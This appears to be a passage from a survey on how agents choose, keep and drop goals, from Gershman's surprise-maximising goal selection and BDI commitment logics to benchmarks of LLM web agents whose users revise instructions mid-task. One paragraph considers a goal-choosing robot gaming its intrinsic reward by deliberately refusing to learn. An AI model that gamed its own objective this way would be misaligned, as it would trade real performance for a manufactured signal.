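Gershman models an agent that chooses its own goals using two Markov decision processes. The agent chooses actions in the lower-level process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process, and chooses goals in the one above it, the meta-level decision process. A meta-level state is a pair (g, ω), where g is the current goal and ω describes the features of the agent that affect its choice of goal. A meta-level action is the choice of a new goal, which determines the lower-level reward function.

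An OaK agent that switches options from "get a full tray" to "go to the dock" still judges both by the same reward, whereas Gershman's agent replaces its lower-level reward function when it switches goals. Gershman calls the value function of the meta-level process a subjective function. It depends on the agent's own features, so two robots in the same kitchen can score the same goal differently.

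The meta-level needs a rule for scoring goals. If the agent simply chose the goal with the highest value, it would keep going back to the nearest easy one. Gershman's proposal is that the agent should maximise the total prediction error it can expect. The prediction error at a step from s to s' is

δ = R(s) + γV̂(s') − V̂(s),

where R is the reward for the current goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the true value V. A positive δ means that things are going better than the agent expected. The score for a goal is the expected discounted sum of these errors,

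U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …].

The rewards in this sum add up to V(s₀), by the definition of value. The estimates add up to

(γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)) + γ(γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)) + … = −V̂(s₀),

because everything in the middle cancels. The result is

U = V − V̂,

the true value of the goal minus the agent's estimate of it. The cancellation requires V̂ to stay frozen, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors. If the agent revised its estimate of the hall between entering and leaving it, the two hall terms would no longer match.

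The algebra is the same as in potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. In shaping, the leftover term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. Here too, once the agent has a goal, the policy that maximises U also maximises V, so the agent pursues the goal efficiently. But V̂(s₀) differs between goals, so it affects which goal the agent chooses. Gershman's rule therefore accounts for the children who picked an arbitrary game and then played it efficiently.

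Suppose the robot has three possible goals.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry one cup to the study | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| carry a full tray upstairs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| open a cellar door that has no key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises value chooses the cup, whereas one that maximises U chooses the tray, because the tray is the only goal that will turn out better than expected. As the robot practises, its estimate for the tray rises from 0.2 towards 0.6 and the tray's U falls towards 0. Once the estimate is accurate, the robot no longer prefers the tray to the cup or the door. Gershman compares this with the way people get used to good fortune.

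With all three scores at 0, the robot has no reason to prefer anything, so Gershman also describes a mixture of the two rules,

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the tray initially scores 0.44 and the cup 0.18. After learning, the tray scores 0.12 and the robot goes back to the cup. In this example, the robot starts with the tray whenever α is below about 0.57. But if nobody adds new goals to the list, it ends up carrying cups for good, so endless learning also requires an endless supply of goals.

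Gershman points out that a robot that chooses its own rewards would gain nothing by making everything rewarding, since it would soon expect those rewards and U would be 0. The robot could instead cheat by refusing to learn. If it kept its estimate for the tray at 0.2, every trip upstairs would be a pleasant surprise. Gershman replies that slower learning reduces the value the agent obtains, but this loss matters less to the agent when α is smaller.

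U can also be negative. If the robot's estimate for a goal is 0.7 and the true value is 0.3, then U is −0.4, so the robot avoids the goal and may never discover its mistake. An agent that pursued errors of either sign would discover it, but would also spend time on goals that turn out worse than estimated.

Gershman uses this asymmetry to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing. They tend to underestimate their risk, so a test is likely to bring bad news. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that rewarded them half the time to one that always did, but only if a coloured light signalled the outcome in advance. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the delayed reward, so the signal that it was coming was good news. The explanation fits both cases, but it would also fit the opposite behaviour if the estimates had erred in the other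 direction. A stricter test would measure what people or animals expect before they choose.

### Estimating a surprise in advance

To choose the tray, the robot has to calculate that U is 0.4, which requires the true value, V, of 0.6. But its best estimate of V is V̂, which is 0.2. If it puts that estimate into the formula, U is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the result is also 0 for every other goal. The agent needs information about V that V̂ does not yet contain. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate which goals will produce positive errors, but also that the theory is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

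The agent could learn to predict its own errors. Gershman mentions a 2025 algorithm by Parker and Sheppard that keeps a running estimate of the prediction errors each action leads to, and favours actions with high estimates. A robot could do the same for goals. If goals that involve carrying things have usually turned out 0.3 better than it expected, it can guess that the tray will too. But a robot confident in this pattern could add 0.3 to V̂ for the tray, and U would then be about 0.1 before the robot had carried anything. For the tray to remain an attractive goal, the robot must update V̂ only from direct experience and not from the error predictor's estimates.

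Another way is to compare an up-to-date estimate with an older copy. If the recent estimate for the tray is 0.35 and last week's was 0.2, the gap of 0.15 suggests that the true value is higher still. This measures learning progress, but only for goals the agent has already tried. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) reduced that limitation by training a language-model agent to predict its own success rate from the wording of a goal. The agent could then use what it learned from growing one kind of plant to predict its success at similar goals. In their tests, only this method let the agent master all of a large, changing set of goals.

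The formula also works poorly for skills the agent doesn't have yet. Gershman defines V and V̂ for a given policy. If the robot currently drops every tray and estimates this correctly, both are 0 and so is U, even if a week of practice would raise V to 0.6. The tray in the table has a U of 0.4 only because the robot is already better at carrying it than it estimates. To favour new skills, the agent would have to use the value of the policy it could learn, which is even harder to estimate. Learning progress has a milder version of this problem, since an agent sees no progress until practice begins to improve its performance.

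### What the designs keep fixed

| Design | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| potential-based shaping | the bonus for each step | the main reward |
| OaK | features, subtasks, options and models | the reward as the final standard |
| LeCun's architecture | the critic, subgoals and cost weights | the list of intrinsic costs |
| autotelic agent with learning progress | the goals it practises | the progress rule and usually the test of success |
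| Gershman's agent | the goal and the lower-level reward function | the formula for U and the weight α |

In shaping and OaK, the final goal stays fixed whatever the agent does or learns, and only subgoals change. LeCun's agent has fixed cost functions, but the trade-off between them depends on the configurator.

For the other two designs, the answer depends on the level. The tray's score falls from 0.4 to 0 over the week only because of what the robot has learned, so the scores are not fixed, but the formula that produces them is. Adding more levels would only move the fixed part higher. If the agent could choose its own α, for example, it would need a rule for choosing α, and nothing in the design would let it revise that rule. Amir and colleagues encountered the same regress when they asked how people could use their values to choose their goals.

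State augmentation could merge the two levels into one, but moving the fixed part up a level still makes a practical difference. An observer can predict what an OaK agent will work towards from its reward function, but can predict from the formula for U only that the agent will lose interest in whatever it has mastered. Two robots with the same formula and different experience may pursue entirely different goals.

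The standard for judging goals also matters. An OaK agent deletes a subgoal that does not help it earn reward. Gershman's agent has no such standard, so carrying trays upstairs and throwing them downstairs are equally good goals if they are equally surprising. A robot that only maximises U would not suit a household that wants tea every morning, because the score for making tea falls to 0 once the robot can make it reliably and has learned that it can. The designer could fix this by adding a permanent reward for doing what the household asks, but the robot would then have a main reward again.

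## When an agent should keep a goal and when it should drop it

An agent that can choose its goals also has to decide how long to keep them. Suppose the drinks robot sets off for the study with a cup of tea. If it stops at every step to compare this delivery with everything else it could be doing, the tea will go cold. If it never reconsiders, it may carry the tea to an owner who has already left the house.

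### Intentions and commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this problem in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. Someone who decides on Sunday to take the bus to work on Monday can plan to read a report on the way, and can turn down a parking space without deliberating. But the decision saves effort only if they don't keep reconsidering it. If they reopen the question every time the weather changes, they have to deliberate as much on Monday as if they had decided nothing. Bratman accepted that people should still reconsider sometimes, for example if the bus drivers go on strike.

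Michael Bratman's theory of intention inspired belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These agents have beliefs about the world, desires that may conflict, and intentions, which are the desires they have committed to pursuing. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy involves no such commitment, because it selects each action based only on the current state.

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, 1990) gives conditions for keeping a goal. In its logic, an agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is false, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes p is true or will never be true. A second version adds a reason for the goal, q, and the agent may also drop the goal once it believes q is false.

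If p is "the owner has had tea" and there is no q, the robot has to keep going even after its owner asks for coffee instead, because the owner hasn't had tea and still could. If q is "the owner wants tea", the robot can stop. The same device works for subgoals. A robot that boils water only to make tea can turn off the kettle when it gives up on the tea.

In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three levels of commitment for BDI agents. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent drops the intention in both cases, and also when the intention no longer matches any of its goals.

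| What the robot learns on its way | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone has already brought the owner tea | drops | drops | drops |
| there is no tea left in the house | keeps | drops | drops |
| the owner would now prefer coffee | keeps | keeps | drops |

The last row assumes that delivering tea stops being one of the robot's goals when its owner's wishes change, but open-minded commitment depends on some other process to make that change. None of the three strategies accounts for better opportunities. If the robot passes a room full of thirsty guests, delivering the tea to the study is still possible and still one of its goals, so even an open-minded robot may continue to the study.

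### Logics of goal change

In *Goal Change*, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005) describe how an agent's goals should change when people make and cancel requests. They represent the agent's goals by the set of futures it finds acceptable. A request for tea removes every future in which nobody gets tea. Cancelling the request restores those futures, except for any that a later request has also ruled out. Only the person who made a request can cancel it. The agent rejects any request that conflicts with its present goals, because accepting it would leave no acceptable futures, and this logic treats an agent with no acceptable futures as having every possible goal.

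Under these rules, a request the agent turns down has no later effect. Suppose the robot has time to make only one drink. The owner asks for tea, a guest asks for coffee, and the owner then cancels the tea. The robot turned down the coffee while it was committed to tea, so it now has nothing to do. The robot would also keep a goal it had discovered to be impossible.

*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (Shapiro and Brewka, 2007) solves both problems by having the agent remember every request that nobody has cancelled. After each event, the agent goes through the requests from highest to lowest priority and adopts each one that is compatible with its beliefs and the requests it has already adopted. In the example, the robot would now make the coffee. The agent drops a goal it believes is impossible, but can adopt the goal again if it discovers that this belief was wrong.

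*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) uses a similar procedure for an agent's own goals. The agent deactivates a goal that conflicts with a more important one, but doesn't delete it. In the paper's example, a woman wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows the PhD is incompatible with each of the other two. Then she goes bankrupt, and being rich becomes impossible. The table adds a further event, in which she learns that the bankruptcy was a clerical error.

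| Her active goals | Plain deletion | Shapiro and Brewka | Khan and Lespérance |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | rich, happy | rich, happy | rich, happy |
| after the bankruptcy | happy | PhD | PhD |
| after learning of the error | happy | rich, happy | cannot arise |

With plain deletion, she crosses off the PhD at the start because it conflicts with being rich, so it is no longer on her list when the bankruptcy removes the conflict. The other two methods restore the PhD. They differ in the last row because Khan and Lespérance model the agent's knowledge, which can't turn out to be false, while Shapiro and Brewka model its beliefs.

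Khan and Lespérance also require a strict order of priority among goals. Shapiro and Brewka allow ties, and when two equally important goals conflict, an unrelated event may change which one their agent chooses. A strict order prevents this, but someone has to decide which goal comes first.

An agent that drops a goal should also drop any subgoal it adopted only to achieve that goal. Khan and Lespérance suggest storing the subgoal together with its parent, as "boil water and serve tea". When the agent drops "serve tea", it deletes every entry that implies serving tea, including this one.

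Neither method produces much commitment in Bratman's sense. After the bankruptcy, the woman stops pursuing happiness, although she has not achieved it, found it impossible or decided against it. With Shapiro and Brewka's method, she would abandon the PhD on learning of the clerical error even if she were a week from finishing, because progress towards a goal does not affect its priority. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent is an idealisation, and that recalculating its goals at every step could waste resources.

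Conversation can change goals in less orderly ways. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) adds a model from family therapy to Khan and Lespérance's logic. Suppose Fred wants to watch a film or play cards, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. Fred may end up wanting any combination of what both proposed, what only he proposed, what only Barney proposed and what neither proposed, or none of these, which gives 16 possible styles of response. An obedient Fred adopts both of Barney's suggestions, while a contrary one might insist on going out instead. The model describes how people respond to each other and doesn't imply that all 16 styles are sensible.

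### Bold and cautious agents

Ideally, an agent would reconsider a goal only when doing so would change its mind, but it usually can't know this without reconsidering. Designers therefore have to choose how often it should reconsider. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulation for comparing such policies. A robot in a grid pushes tiles into holes while the world changes, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best policy would depend heavily on the environment.

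Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simpler version, where agents scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, while cautious agents planned again after every step. Holes could disappear while an agent was planning. All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents spent so much time planning. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone.

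A small calculation shows how the two factors interact. Suppose a robot takes 50 seconds to walk to a guest, in ten stages, and the guest may cancel the order at any moment. A bold robot plans once at the start and learns of a cancellation only when it arrives. A cautious robot plans before each stage, so it notices a cancellation immediately and turns to the next order. An alert robot plans only once but also learns of cancellations immediately.

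| Planning time | Chance of cancellation per second | Bold | Cautious | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2% | 64 | 56 | 67 |
| 1 second | 2% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 seconds | 0.2% | 59 | 32 | 62 |
| 5 seconds | 2% | 22 | 11 | 35 |

The last three columns show successful deliveries per hour. The cautious robot beats the bold one only in the second row, where planning is quick and guests often cancel. The alert robot is best in every row because it reconsiders only when it has a specific reason to. Kinny and Georgeff likewise found that bold agents did better when they also replanned whenever their target disappeared. This advantage depends on a quick, reliable signal. A robot that had to phone the guest to check for cancellations would lose much of it.

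### Noticing that something is wrong

In 2010, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha proposed goal-driven autonomy, a more general way to react to surprises. It is a cycle of four steps, which the robot might go through as follows.

1. Detect a discrepancy. The robot's plan predicts a dry kitchen floor, but the robot finds a puddle.
2. Explain it. The robot looks for a cause that fits what it observes, such as a spilled glass or a leaking dishwasher.
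3. Form a goal. If the cause is a spill, the robot forms the goal of mopping the floor, and if it is a leak, the goal of shutting off the water.
4. Manage the goals. The robot decides whether to deal with the water before, after or instead of delivering the tea.

The robot needs to explain the puddle before choosing a goal, because different causes can require different goals. A robot that started mopping without finding the cause would keep mopping while the dishwasher leaked. The cycle also covers a case that the commitment strategies leave out, in which the delivery is still possible and still wanted but something more urgent has come up.

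Molineaux and colleagues tested the cycle in a naval simulation. People had to tell their agent which situations call for which goals, so it could respond only to problems its designers had thought of. In 2011, Ulit Jaidee, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Aha built a version that learned from experience what to expect and which goals to choose. But learning adds another difficulty, because when events don't match the agent's expectations, the world may have changed or the agent may not have learned enough yet.

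### Dropping a goal when its value falls

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, September 2026) presents an exploration method that gives an agent a simple test for when to keep a goal and when to drop it. The agent explores without a main reward by setting itself places to reach. It estimates V(s, g), a score between 0 and 1 for how easily it can reach goal g from state s. If the goal is k steps away and nothing is random, V is γᵏ. The agent multiplies V by the goal's novelty, which is one divided by the number of past visits, and picks the goal with the highest product.

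The agent records the value of V when it chooses a goal. If V later falls below the recorded value, the agent drops the goal and chooses again from a fresh set of candidates.

| Event | Steps to the cellar | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot chooses the cellar | 10 | 0.35 | |
| it walks four steps | 6 | 0.53 | keep |
| it finds a door locked and has to go around | 9 | 0.39 | keep |
| the way around is blocked too | 12 | 0.28 | drop |

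If the estimates are exact and nothing is random, V never falls while the agent follows the best route, so the agent keeps each goal until reaching it. A fall in V therefore means that the agent has had bad luck or that its estimates were wrong, and in both cases the goal is a worse target than it seemed.

The rule also makes the robot more tolerant of setbacks as it makes progress. Right after choosing the cellar, it gives up if it slips back a single step. After four steps towards the cellar, it gives up only if a setback adds more than four steps, and after eight, only if it adds more than eight.

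Yang and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives that chose goals the same way. One agent kept each goal until it reached it or the episode ended, and the other looked for a better goal at every step. Across a range of mazes and control tasks, with 20 runs per task, agents using the rule averaged 86.0% coverage of the space over the course of training, compared with 83.5% for agents that reconsidered at every step and 82.5% for those that kept their goals.

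Keeping one goal for the whole episode worked badly in a maze with a room that agents could enter by accident but not leave, because the goal could become unreachable partway through. Agents that reconsidered their goal at every step never settled on one. Agents that used the rule for dropping goals dropped them less often as their estimates improved, and eventually stopped.

The gains from the rule were modest. An earlier method, AdaGoal, covered 78.7%, so choosing goals well mattered about as much as knowing when to drop them. These agents also had no specific place they needed to reach, so they lost little by dropping a goal. But someone who asks a household robot for tea would want it to go around two locked doors rather than switch to an easier task. The rule checks only whether the goal has become harder to reach, not whether a better one has become available.

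### Why people hold on to goals

People also pay less attention to better alternatives once they are pursuing a goal. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 people played a game in which they filled nets with octopus, crab or fish. Each net could hold only one type, and only a full net earned a reward. The amounts on offer drifted from round to round and sometimes jumped. A player could switch types at any time, but had to empty the net first.

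Holton and colleagues compared the players with a nearly optimal model that simulated future offers and chose whichever type was likely to fill the net soonest. The players stuck with their current type for longer than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. Near the end, better offers for other types had lost much of their influence, and a collapse in the supply of the current type affected the players' choices more.

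Persisting with a goal seems to involve attention as well as choice. In a separate session, the three symbols flashed up between choices, and the players had to remember where each had been. They were more accurate for the symbol they were collecting, and the players with the largest gap in accuracy also tended to persist the longest.

The researchers then tested 23 patients with brain lesions. The five with damage to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, persisted less and needed fewer rounds to fill a net than the other patients. They performed about as well as healthy people of the same age. Five patients is a small group, and persisting less helped them only because persistence was a disadvantage in this game.

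Players had to throw away their catch if they switched, so they may have avoided switching simply because they hated the waste. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) removed this loss. Participants collected three types of token and earned points for every set of seven. They could switch between types freely and keep every token. In each block of 30 rounds, one type was easier to get than the other two, and the easy type changed from block to block.

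Suppose a player needs seven tokens of one type to complete a set and has five hat tokens and no cat tokens. The chance of getting a token is 20% per round for hats and 80% for cats. Finishing the hats will take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, while a full set of cats will take 7/0.8 = 8.75, so the player should collect cats. But when progress and prospects conflicted, participants more often chose the type with the most progress. Telling them how large the differences in probability were, but not which type was easiest, reduced this bias without eliminating it.

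Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the choices with a quantity they call momentum, which is the fraction of the goal already completed multiplied by the current rate of progress. In the example, the hats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 and the cats have none, so a player guided by momentum continues with the hats. In another experiment, the sets had different sizes. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to finish either set, but has completed a larger fraction of the cars. The momentum model fitted people's choices better than models based on the remaining tokens.

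### When persistence is efficient

Holton, Niv and O’Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that persistence like this can make sense outside the laboratory. Much of their argument extends Bratman's. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop and ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. If they change their mind in the afternoon, they have to plan a new meal, and the housemate's trip is wasted.

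Commitment can also protect a good decision from the kind of preference reversal Strotz studied. A person who stops noticing takeaway restaurants after deciding to cook won't have to resist them at dinner time. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly note some evidence that goals suppress temptations in this way, but say that few computational studies have examined this effect.

People become attached to a goal before they have invested anything in it. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and only then learned what each would require. They tended to stick with their first choice even though they had not started on either goal. A dislike of wasting past effort can't explain this, but the result is what we would expect if people stop weighing the alternatives once they have chosen a goal.

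Simulations by Aenugu and O'Doherty support part of the efficiency argument. Momentum is easier to calculate than a forecast because it needs only a record of past progress. An agent guided by momentum did about as well as one that planned ahead when the chances of getting each token drifted gradually, but it did worse when they suddenly reversed. The laboratory games included sudden changes, so they may make human persistence look more wasteful than it usually is. But the simulations don't show that people persist by the right amount, even when conditions change slowly.

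An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it no longer holds. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for exercise or company but mainly want to win once the game starts. Wanting to win is useful because it is much easier to aim at scoring than at good health. But a player who cares only about winning may keep playing with an injured knee. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the player has forgotten q, the reason for the goal. A goal that includes its reason would let the player stop, but only if they periodically check that the reason still holds.

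## Changing an agent's instructions in the middle of a task

An agent built on a language model, such as one that books flights on the web, usually holds its goal as text. Before each action, the model reads its context, which contains the user's instructions so far, a log of its own actions and the latest web pages. When the user changes their mind, the new instruction is added after the old one, which stays in the context. At every step, the model then has to work out from the whole text which requests still apply.

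How hard it is to change an agent's instructions in the middle of a task depends on the kind of change. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has asked for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles.

| Revision | What the user says next | Does "daytime" still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| addition | only consider nonstop flights | yes |
| replacement | choose an overnight flight instead | no |
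| conditional replacement | overnight is fine if daytime flights cost over $150 more | it depends on the prices |

A model that follows every instruction in its context will handle an added requirement correctly. When a new requirement replaces an old one, the model has to ignore the old one even though it is still in the context. If the replacement is conditional, the model must also look up the prices to tell which requirement applies.

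### DynaRev: 181 web tasks with changing goals

Zhang and colleagues released their benchmark, DynaRev, in October 2026. Of its 181 tasks, 107 involve navigating a website and 74 are longer research tasks that combine information from many pages. A task has seven requirements on average, spread over about three instructions.

The agent receives each revision when it reaches a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first list of flights. A language model judges when this has happened. An interruption at a fixed point, say 60% of the way through, would come before some agents had found anything and when others had almost finished. In a sample of tasks, the first revision arrived 57% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points.

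| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average share of requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 70% | 43 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.5% | 74% | 33 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60% | 51 |
| Claude-Opus-5-5 | 36.5% | 68% | 44 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 28.2% | 60% | 25 |

The DeepSeek model also graded the answers, which may have helped its own score.

If the DeepSeek agent had met each of seven requirements independently 70% of the time, it would have completed only about 8% of the tasks. It completed 43%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. On 18% of the tasks, it met less than a tenth of the requirements. This suggests that in many runs the agent failed at nearly the whole task, rather than missing a single revision.

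Agents that reacted to a revision also did not always satisfy it. The grader assessed the first three actions after each revision and judged 67% to 69% of the responses appropriate, depending on the model. When the DeepSeek agent responded appropriately, it met 68% of the revision's requirements, compared with 64% when it didn't. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, but chose the more expensive one.

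### How much of the failure comes from revision

Agents might have failed these tasks even if the user had never changed anything. To check, Zhang and colleagues took 30 tasks in which the user only added to the request, and also ran them with the complete request given at the start. The table shows the average share of requirements met across the five models.

| Tasks | Whole request at the start | Request in stages |
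|---|---|---|
| website navigation | 88% | 88% |
| longer research | 51% | 53% |

The timing of the instructions had almost no effect, while the type of task changed results by more than 35 points. Of the 150 pairs of runs, 48 went better when the request came in stages, 42 went worse and 60 came out the same. Qwen gained about 14 points when the request came in stages and Claude lost about 14, but each had only 30 tasks. Agents usually took more steps when they received the request in stages.

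So for additions, nearly all the failure in DynaRev comes from the difficulty of the tasks. The comparison doesn't cover replacements, where the agent has to ignore earlier text. All five models scored lower on replacements than on additions in the navigation tasks, but higher in the research tasks. Since replacements and additions were tested on different tasks, neither result isolates the effect of replacing a requirement.

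Studies that hold the final task constant find a larger effect when users replace or withdraw requirements. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built the IntentFlux benchmark from coding, mathematics, database and writing tasks. They hid each request in a conversation full of values the user later replaced and constraints the user later withdrew. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79 of the 83 tasks with right-or-wrong answers when it received the final request in one message, but only 33 after the heaviest revisions.

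Length explains only a small part of such losses. In a test with another model, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation in which nothing changed, and 0.47 for an equally long one with revisions. But the conversations with revisions also introduced requirements gradually, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from replacements alone.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested different kinds of change separately. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of school mathematics problems when it got each in one message. Its accuracy fell to 97% when the user corrected two values along the way, and to 87.5% when the user switched between related tasks twice, as when someone goes from finding a restaurant to booking a table. When the user made both kinds of change and also gave the information gradually, accuracy fell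 to 80.5%.

Making a task harder can also lower accuracy more when the instructions are revised along the way. Tack and colleagues made database questions harder by removing a hint. This reduced GPT 5.5's accuracy by 3.6% when each question came in one message, and by 9% when the question changed over a conversation.

These findings are compatible with DynaRev's. An added requirement or a corrected value does little harm, but many outdated requirements in a conversation can cause most of the failures on tasks the model could otherwise do. IntentFlux is deliberately difficult, since it keeps a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. Conversations with ordinary users probably contain fewer such constraints.

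Parts of an outdated request can also remain in the agent's work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user changes the starting point. In the failed run, the agent receives the message but leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route.

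InterruptBench has 165 web tasks and tests older models than DynaRev. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time when the update came a fifth of the way through the task and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. A late update leaves more work to correct, and Opus seems to have been better than Sonnet at correcting it. Success also rose with the number of updates, but each update contained information the agent needed, so this doesn't show that interruptions themselves help.

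### Rewriting the request without restarting

One way to deal with outdated text is to replace all the instructions with a single up-to-date request, and another is to start over. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared these options on a subset of DynaRev, using only the DeepSeek model. They applied each change when a revision arrived, and whenever they reset the browser, they also cleared the history.

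| What happens at each revision | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| continue as before | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| rewrite the instructions as one request | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| clear the history | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| clear the history and rewrite | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| reset the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| reset the browser and rewrite | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Rewriting the instructions while leaving everything else in place worked best. It makes the agent more like the goal-conditioned agents described earlier, in which a new goal overwrites the old one. Resetting the browser discarded progress, such as searches and filters that were still valid, and some agents ran out of steps while repeating them.

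IntentFlux tried something similar with a separate model that kept a list of the current requirements. This raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, well below the 0.78 for a single clean message, because the old conversation remained in the context. Simple recaps that used as many model calls did about as well as the list, so its exact format may not matter. Two standard tools for compressing the conversation made little difference, possibly because a summary can preserve an old value alongside its replacement.

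### What to keep after a revision

When a user rewrites the request, the agent learns what the user wants now, but not which of its finished work is still usable. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, acknowledged 88% of goal changes in retail customer service without passing the customer to a human. But the paper classed 89% of the model's tool calls in retail as redundant, often because it repeated a lookup it had just made.

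*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) treats a change of instructions in the middle of a task as a choice between keeping, patching and discarding each finished result. Patching means repairing a result with less work than redoing it would take. For example, suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then by rating, and is about to rank what remains. If its instructions change at that point, it has to make this choice for the search results and for each filtered list.

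| The user says | Search | Location filter | Rating filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "also check the reviews" | keep | keep | keep |
| "never mind the fancy options" | keep | keep | discard |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | keep | discard | discard |

In the second case, the agent also patches the ranking step so that it covers the longer list of hotels. The third case is the tricky one because the rating filter ran on hotels in the wrong area, so its result is useless too, even though the user never mentioned ratings.

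Agents could ask a language model, one step at a time, whether each step's result can be reused. Chowdhury proves that if the model is given only a step's own requirement and whether the user has changed it, no fixed rule can always avoid reusing outdated results and also be the most efficient in every case.

The proof uses two cases. In the first, the rating filter ran on a list of the user's favourite hotels, which doesn't depend on location. In the second, it ran on the output of the location filter. The user then asks for somewhere near the airport. The judge has the same information in both cases, that the step requires a minimum rating and that the user hasn't changed it, so it must give the same answer. If it keeps the result, the agent reuses an outdated list in the second case, and if it discards or patches the result, the agent does unnecessary work in the first.

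A more intelligent judge would face the same problem, because it would still lack the information it needs. Telling the judge whether each step's inputs are still valid would be enough in principle, but the models Chowdhury tested often misused this information. He instead asks the model only what the user has changed. An ordinary program then marks every step that depended on the changed requirement, and every later step that used the results of those steps. If the model answers correctly, the record of dependencies is complete, and the planner can find the way to finish that takes the least work, this method is safe and completes the task with the least work.

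Chowdhury compared the methods on 188 artificial plans with 631 steps in total. The percentages show how much of the possible saving over a full restart each method achieved, and the numbers in brackets show how many outdated results it reused.

| Model | Judging each step | Judging each step, with the status of its inputs | Classifying the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
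| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible saving when it judged each step, and 90% when it classified the change once, even though the revisions were loosely worded. All of its mistakes came from one phrase, "that's more than I need", which it misread as a change of preference, so the agent redid work it could have kept. With perfect decisions, reusing valid work was 43% cheaper than restarting.

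Judging each step can work well when the steps don't depend much on one another. In another benchmark, where the goal was a checklist of separate conditions, this method achieved 98.5% of the possible saving and reused one outdated result in 150 tasks.

These results come from only three models, none recent. Chowdhury generated the revisions from templates or paraphrased them instead of collecting them from users. The method also relies on a complete record of dependencies, which his test environments supplied automatically. If the record might be incomplete, the agent can assume a step depends on everything, which is safe but means redoing more work.

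### Recording what each step depends on

A conversation history shows what the agent did and in what order, but not which requirement each step served. The model has to infer this from the text after every revision. Designers can avoid this by having the agent record which requirement each step serves as it works, much as Khan and Lespérance stored each subgoal with its parent.

The software that runs the agent can collect much of this record itself. In *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a program logs which data each step reads. When the user changes something, it stops or redoes only the steps that read the changed data and any steps that used their results. In two applications, this took 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31% to 44% fewer than redoing everything after the first conflict. In all 48 test cases where the detailed log was missing, the program restarted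 the whole task.

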